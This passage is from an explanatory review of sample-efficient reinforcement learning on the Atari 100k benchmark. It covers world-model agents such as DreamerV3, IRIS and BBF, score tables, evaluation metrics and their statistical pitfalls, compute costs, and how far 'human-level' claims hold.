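During training, the model also has to redraw the screen from h and z, which forces them to hold enough information about it. Another loss trains the predicted codes to match those computed from real screens. A further loss, with a tenth of the weight, makes the real codes easier to predict. Too much of this would leave the codes with almost no information, so these two losses stop applying once the two sets of codes differ by less than a fixed amount. The policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, using h and z directly, so the model doesn't need to draw the imagined screens.

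Rewards are a problem for an agent with fixed settings, because a point is worth 1 in Pong while scores in Up N Down run to tens of thousands. DreamerV3 predicts rewards and values on a compressed scale,

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

where 1 becomes 0.69 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. When it updates the policy, it also divides the returns by their typical range, unless that range is below 1. This keeps a fixed bonus for trying varied actions from being too strong in one game and too weak in another, and it avoids magnifying noise where rewards are rare.

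With these methods, Hafner and colleagues used the same learning rate, loss weights and other core settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to robot control and Minecraft. But they adjusted the amount of training per step for each benchmark and used a smaller network for the control tasks.

They also tested which training signals the world model needed, on 14 tasks from different domains. Performance depended mostly on training the model to redraw the screen, and less on training it to predict rewards and values. EfficientZero never redraws the screen, but it also did far worse without a training signal from the observations. Both results suggest that rewards alone are too sparse to train a good world model from limited play.

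DreamerV3 and IRIS are good at different games. DreamerV3 scored 3,377 in Frostbite and 46,910 in Up N Down, compared with 259 and 3,546 for IRIS. But IRIS scored 84 in Breakout and 15 in Pong, where DreamerV3 scored only 10 and −4. Breakout and Pong both depend on a ball a few pixels wide, which makes up very little of the picture the model learns to redraw.

Later agents mostly vary what the model predicts. STORM (2023) and TWISTER (2025) predict an internal state, as DreamerV3 does, but use a Transformer instead of a recurrent network. TWISTER also learns to identify the true future state among alternatives, given the actions taken. A successor to IRIS, described in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), uses tokens for the unpredictable part of each step. DIAMOND (2024) predicts pixels with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in stages to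 produce a frame. Simulus, from *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), predicts tokens and adds a reward for exploration. It also selects the model's training recordings by priority instead of evenly.

### Can a new policy learn inside the finished model?

In July 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* reported a test of whether agents that play well after training in imagined games have accurate models of the real one. The team trained five agents as usual and froze their world models. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each model, using the agent's own learning method, and tried it in the real game.

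The table shows the average Pong scores over 20 games, and the number of Atari 100k games in which the new policy did worse than the original agent.

| Agent | Original agent, Pong | New policy, Pong | Games with a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Pong only |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
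| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

Random play scores −20.7 in Pong, so the new policies from DreamerV3 and STORM had learned nothing useful there. The team left DIAMOND out of the other games because each would have taken about 17 days of computing.

The size of the drop varied widely. Simulus's new policy kept most of the original score in Freeway (30.8 against 31.6) and Breakout (138 against 162), but in Kangaroo the score fell from 8,220 to 0. STORM's new policy scored 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns more than 10,000 points. Scoring so far below random play suggests that the policy had learned some useless behavior.

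The team also let a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside the frozen models. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's, and the paddle did not respond properly to actions in STORM's. These errors did not appear when the agents' own policies played. The models seem to have been reliable mainly in situations their own agents tended to reach.

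These results all come from one seed per agent, so any single score could be far off. For example, the team's copy of TWISTER scored 0 in Freeway, where the published score is 32. But the same pattern appears across four agents and most of the games, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

To explain this, the team proposes that the world model may act mainly as local data augmentation. It produces variations on what the agent is currently doing, and new real play keeps correcting it. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, it fails in the real game, and the model then trains on the recording of that failure. A policy trained in a frozen model never gets this correction. On this view, the agents are more like model-free ones than they appear, which recalls van Hasselt and colleagues' argument that replay can provide much of the benefit of a model.

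The team tested the idea by freezing the models partway through training while the agents kept playing and learning. Each run lasted 1.5 times as long as usual. The table shows the final Pong scores.

| Model frozen at | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| 50% of the usual budget | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
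| 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Constant correction is not the whole explanation. If it were, freezing the model should have hurt every agent, and freezing it earlier should have hurt more. DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER did get worse, but DIAMOND lost least when its model froze earliest, and Simulus did not get worse. Simulus's existing policy could still play well with a frozen model, even though a new policy could not learn Pong in a frozen model. Part of the problem may be that a new policy's mistakes lead to situations the model has learned little about.

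Small objects are also part of the explanation. The team retrained the models on recorded Pong with an extra loss for errors in the ball's pixels, much as SimPLe's clipped loss had kept the background from dominating. New policies trained in these models scored 6 to 12 points higher for every agent except STORM, but the best average was still only −1.0. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team used the scores it reported to choose the weight of the extra loss. With the other two weights it tried, DreamerV3 did worse than with no extra loss.

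A fixed world model can be good enough to train a policy in. The new policy trained inside Simulus's model outscored the original agent in Demon Attack, Hero and Krull. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) say in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that earlier models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, by practising inside its world model.

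## How far did scores rise, and what does "human-level" mean here?

The mean human-normalized score on Atari 100k rose from 0.443 with SimPLe in 2019 to 2.247 with BBF in 2023, and the median rose from 0.144 to 0.917. EfficientZero exceeded the human level of 1.0 on both measures in 2021, and the best scores have risen more slowly since.

| Year | Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
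| 2019 | SimPLe | 0.443 | 0.144 | – | 5 |
| 2019 | Data-efficient Rainbow | 0.285 | 0.161 | – | 5 |
| 2020 | CURL | 0.381 | 0.175 | – | 20 |
| 2020 | DrQ | 0.357 | 0.268 | – | 5 |
| 2020 | SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 | – | 10 |
| 2021 | Data-efficient Rainbow, rerun | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 100 |
| 2021 | DrQ, rerun | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.280 | 100 |
| 2021 | SPR, rerun | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.337 | 100 |
| 2021 | EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 | 1.020 | 3 |
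| 2022 | IRIS | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 | 5 |
| 2023 | SR-SPR | 1.272 | 0.685 | 0.631 | 30 |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | 1.25 | 0.49 | – | 5 |
| 2023 | BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 50 |
| 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 2.428 | 1.286 | – | – |
| 2025 | TWISTER | 1.62 | 0.77 | – | 5 |
| 2025 | Simulus | 1.645 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 5 |

Agarwal and colleagues did the three reruns and changed some settings. Their data-efficient Rainbow used 10-step returns instead of 20-step ones. Their DrQ took fewer random actions in training and in the final test, where the share fell from 5% to 0.1%. The DreamerV3 figures are from the 2025 Nature paper; the mean in the 2023 preprint was 1.12.

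The EfficientZero paper gives two sets of averages. The abstract and main table report a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, while the text reports 1.904 and 1.160. Schwarzer and colleagues report a third pair, 1.945 and 1.116. Most of the gap between the first pair and the third comes from Q*bert. Ye and colleagues list 13,782 for that game in their main table, but their three separate runs average 14,449. Q*bert is one of the two middle games that determine EfficientZero's median, so this small difference changes the median.

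### The ranking depends on the metric

A few games can dominate the mean. EfficientZero's score of 414 in Breakout is 14.3 on the normalized scale, because the human tester scored only 30.5. That result contributes 0.55 points to its mean of 1.94 over 26 games. Without Breakout, the mean would be about 1.45. SR-SPR similarly scored ten times the human score in Up N Down, and without that game its mean would fall from 1.27 to 0.92.

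IRIS has a higher mean than the SPR rerun (1.046 against 0.616) and a higher IQM, but SPR has the higher median (0.396 against 0.289). IRIS does very well in some games, such as Boxing and Krull, but poorly in more than half of the benchmark's games.

BBF and EfficientZero are even harder to rank. BBF leads on the mean, the IQM and the optimality gap (0.344 against 0.371, where lower is better). EfficientZero leads on the median and beats the human tester in 14 games, compared with 12 for BBF. But the number of wins doesn't reflect how close each result was. BBF lost narrowly in Bank Heist, where it scored 733 and the tester scored 753, and this counts the same as its loss in Private Eye, where it scored 41 and the tester scored 69,571.

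The two IQMs differ by only 0.025, and EfficientZero's comes from three runs per game, whose scores varied a lot. In Asterix, the runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. In Up N Down, two runs scored more than 20,000, while the third scored 8,096, below the human score of 11,693. A new set of three runs could easily reverse the two agents' ranking.

### How much of a published lead is luck?

Agarwal and colleagues measured this problem by training each of several agents 100 times on every game. They then drew random sets of these runs, treated each set as a separate published experiment, and looked at how much the median varied between sets. The study took 18,200 training runs, each on a single game, and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

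Published medians were a poor guide to which agent was better. With five runs per agent, the 95% confidence interval for DrQ's lead over data-efficient Rainbow was 0.01 to 0.21. For SPR's lead over DrQ, it was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs were not enough to tell which of the two was better. OTRainbow had a higher published median than data-efficient Rainbow (0.204 against 0.161), but the reruns suggested that data-efficient Rainbow may be the better agent.

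Sample medians are also biased, so they are off on average and not only in individual experiments. SPR's expected median was about 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, which is more than a third of its average lead over DrQ. The size and direction of the bias differed between agents, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

The team tested how many runs a fair comparison needs by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. They needed fewer with the IQM. SPR's expected IQM changed by only 0.006 between three runs and 100, while its expected median changed by 0.05. The main practical argument for the IQM is that it requires fewer runs, since few groups can carry out 100.

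Some leads came from how researchers chose which score to report. The CURL team evaluated its agent ten times during training and reported the best result, while other teams reported the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored data-efficient Rainbow the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL. The team behind SUNRISE, an agent that combines several networks, tried eight settings on each game and reported the best result. Agarwal and colleagues gave data-efficient Rainbow a dummy setting that changed nothing, and taking the best of eight results was enough on its own to reproduce much of SUNRISE's lead.

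### Did researchers overlook a simple agent from 2016?

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers also chose the wrong agents to compare against. Most papers on Atari 100k used some version of Rainbow as a baseline because it was among the best agents with 200 million frames of play. That assumes an agent that outperforms others with plenty of data will also do so with little.

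There is a theoretical reason to doubt this. Korkmaz builds on a result for agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of d features. Over K episodes of H steps each, the total reward such an agent loses compared with the best policy grows roughly as

H · (d√K + √d · I · K),

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. More features make the first term larger but usually make I smaller. The first term matters most when K is small, so the simpler agent can win early. The second term grows faster and eventually favours the agent with more features. This proves that rankings can reverse as data increases. It applies to linear estimates and to the hardest environments of a certain class, so it can't show that the same thing happens in Atari.

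Korkmaz trained seven older agents on Atari 100k. One used the dueling network that Wang, Schaul and colleagues introduced in the mid-2010s, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns, as Rainbow does.

| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
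| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The dueling network's median score is far above those of the other six and not far below DrQ's published 0.268. But its mean score is below those of both double Q-learning and C51, so "significantly better" holds only for some measures.

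Some of the percentages in Korkmaz's paper don't match the published scores. Korkmaz puts the dueling network 11% below DrQ, but its median of 0.230 is 14% below DrQ's 0.268. Korkmaz also gives DrQ's reported lead as 82% over data-efficient Rainbow and 35% over OTRainbow, but the medians that Kostrikov and colleagues list give leads of 66% and 31%. Korkmaz finds the dueling network 15% better than a rerun of DrQ, but another rerun, with standard exploration settings, had a median of 0.313, 36% above the dueling network's.

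Kostrikov and colleagues' results table includes DrQ's base agent, which combines a dueling network with double Q-learning and 10-step returns and has a median score of only 0.058. Korkmaz's most serious charge, that they never compared DrQ with the dueling agent it is built on, is therefore incorrect. Korkmaz reports testing a dueling agent with the same settings as DrQ and getting a median of 0.230. It isn't clear why two such similar agents should differ by a factor of four. If the higher figure is right, shifting the images raised scores much less than it seemed to. Korkmaz's broader advice to include simple baselines is sound either way.

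### Does BBF work outside the benchmark?

Years of tuning on the same 26 games could produce agents that only do well on those games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF with sticky actions, which Atari 100k does not use, and found no significant difference. They also tested it on 29 other Atari games, where it scored considerably lower. But DQN also scored lower on those games, and its designers had not used Atari 100k. On both sets of games, BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much play, so the new games seem harder for agents in general.

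The team also removed BBF's components one at a time on the new games, using two updates per step to reduce computation. Most components helped more on these games than on the original 26. This is good evidence that the design is not specific to the benchmark, although all 55 games come from one console.

BBF, SPR and SR-SPR then played for a million steps at two updates per step, with their settings unchanged. SPR and SR-SPR levelled off, and SR-SPR's advantage over SPR disappeared. BBF kept improving. It reached DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and after a million it matched the score Rainbow reached at 20 million.

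Runs like these are also a better guide to the rate of progress than the table of scores. A benchmark with a fixed budget shows how well agents play after two hours, but calculating a doubling time for sample efficiency requires knowing how much play different agents need to reach the same score. Scores can't be converted into amounts of play without the learning curves. If an agent's score has almost stopped rising, reaching a slightly better score in the same two hours could mean needing far less play to match the old one, but the difference may be small if the score is still rising steeply.

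The comparison with DQN gives a rough estimate of how fast data efficiency improved. A 500-fold reduction in play between 2015 and 2023 means that efficiency doubled about nine times in eight years, or once every 11 months. Elsewhere in the paper, Schwarzer and colleagues say that BBF matches DQN trained on 256 hours of play, which is only about 140 times as much as BBF used. That would give a doubling every 13 or 14 months. Both estimates rest on just two agents and one level of performance. DQN's designers weren't trying to save data, so part of the improvement may come from researchers starting to work on the problem.

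### Two hours of play, many hours of training

The two-hour limit covers only time spent playing. The agent can train on its recordings for as long as its designers like, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much computation this takes. The figures below, from Schwarzer and colleagues, are for one run on one game. An A100 is an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU).

| Agent | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
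|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and about 512 processor cores | 8.5 hours | 34 |
| IRIS | Half an A100 | 1 week | 84 |
| SR-SPR, 16 updates per step | A quarter of an A100 | 24 hours | 6 |
| BBF, 8 updates per step | Half an A100 | 10 hours | 5 |

Ye and colleagues report a slightly lower time for EfficientZero, seven hours on four GPUs. BBF's IQM is only 0.025 higher, but it uses a fraction of the computing, which is arguably the bigger advance. This also makes careful testing more practical, though 50 runs on each of the 26 games still take about 6,500 GPU-hours.

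BBF takes more wall-clock time to learn than the human tester, who practised for about two hours. Comparing them by amount of play is fair only if real play is the scarce resource, as in robotics.

### What "human-level" leaves out

An agent can have an IQM above 1 without playing most games as well as a person. BBF reaches the human score in only 12 of the 26 games, and that score comes from a single tester. The IQM leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, equivalent to six or seven games. For BBF, these runs are mostly from the games where it is furthest behind the human score.

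| Game | Random play | Human tester | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 97 | 41 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,100 | 1,233 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 809 | 1,173 |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 149 | 245 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 30,826 | 9,316 | 7,819 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 1,281 | 2,008 |

After two hours of Private Eye, both agents are barely better than random play. The optimality gap reflects these failures because high scores in other games can't offset them.

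A high score is also weak evidence that the agent understands the game as a person would. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by changing the games after training, mostly to make them easier. They did this by editing the console's memory while a game was running. In their version of Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can walk straight across. In Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

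The agents had all trained on 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k budget. They included DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA, along with several that receive a list of the objects on the screen. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, but it lost more than half its score in ten of 15 games that each had one change. Object-based agents handled colour changes well but did badly after most rule changes.

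In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle instead of from the ball. This works well while the opponent keeps moving but fails if it stops.

The team also recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and the changed version. Their scores were higher in the changed version for 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

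This comparison favours the people in one respect, because they had 15 minutes to get used to the changed game and could learn as they played, while the agents' networks were fixed. An agent built to learn quickly might recover after a little practice, but Blüml and colleagues did not test BBF, EfficientZero or any other agent designed for the two-hour budget. Still, if agents rely on such shortcuts after 200 million frames, there is no obvious reason why agents with far less experience would avoid them.
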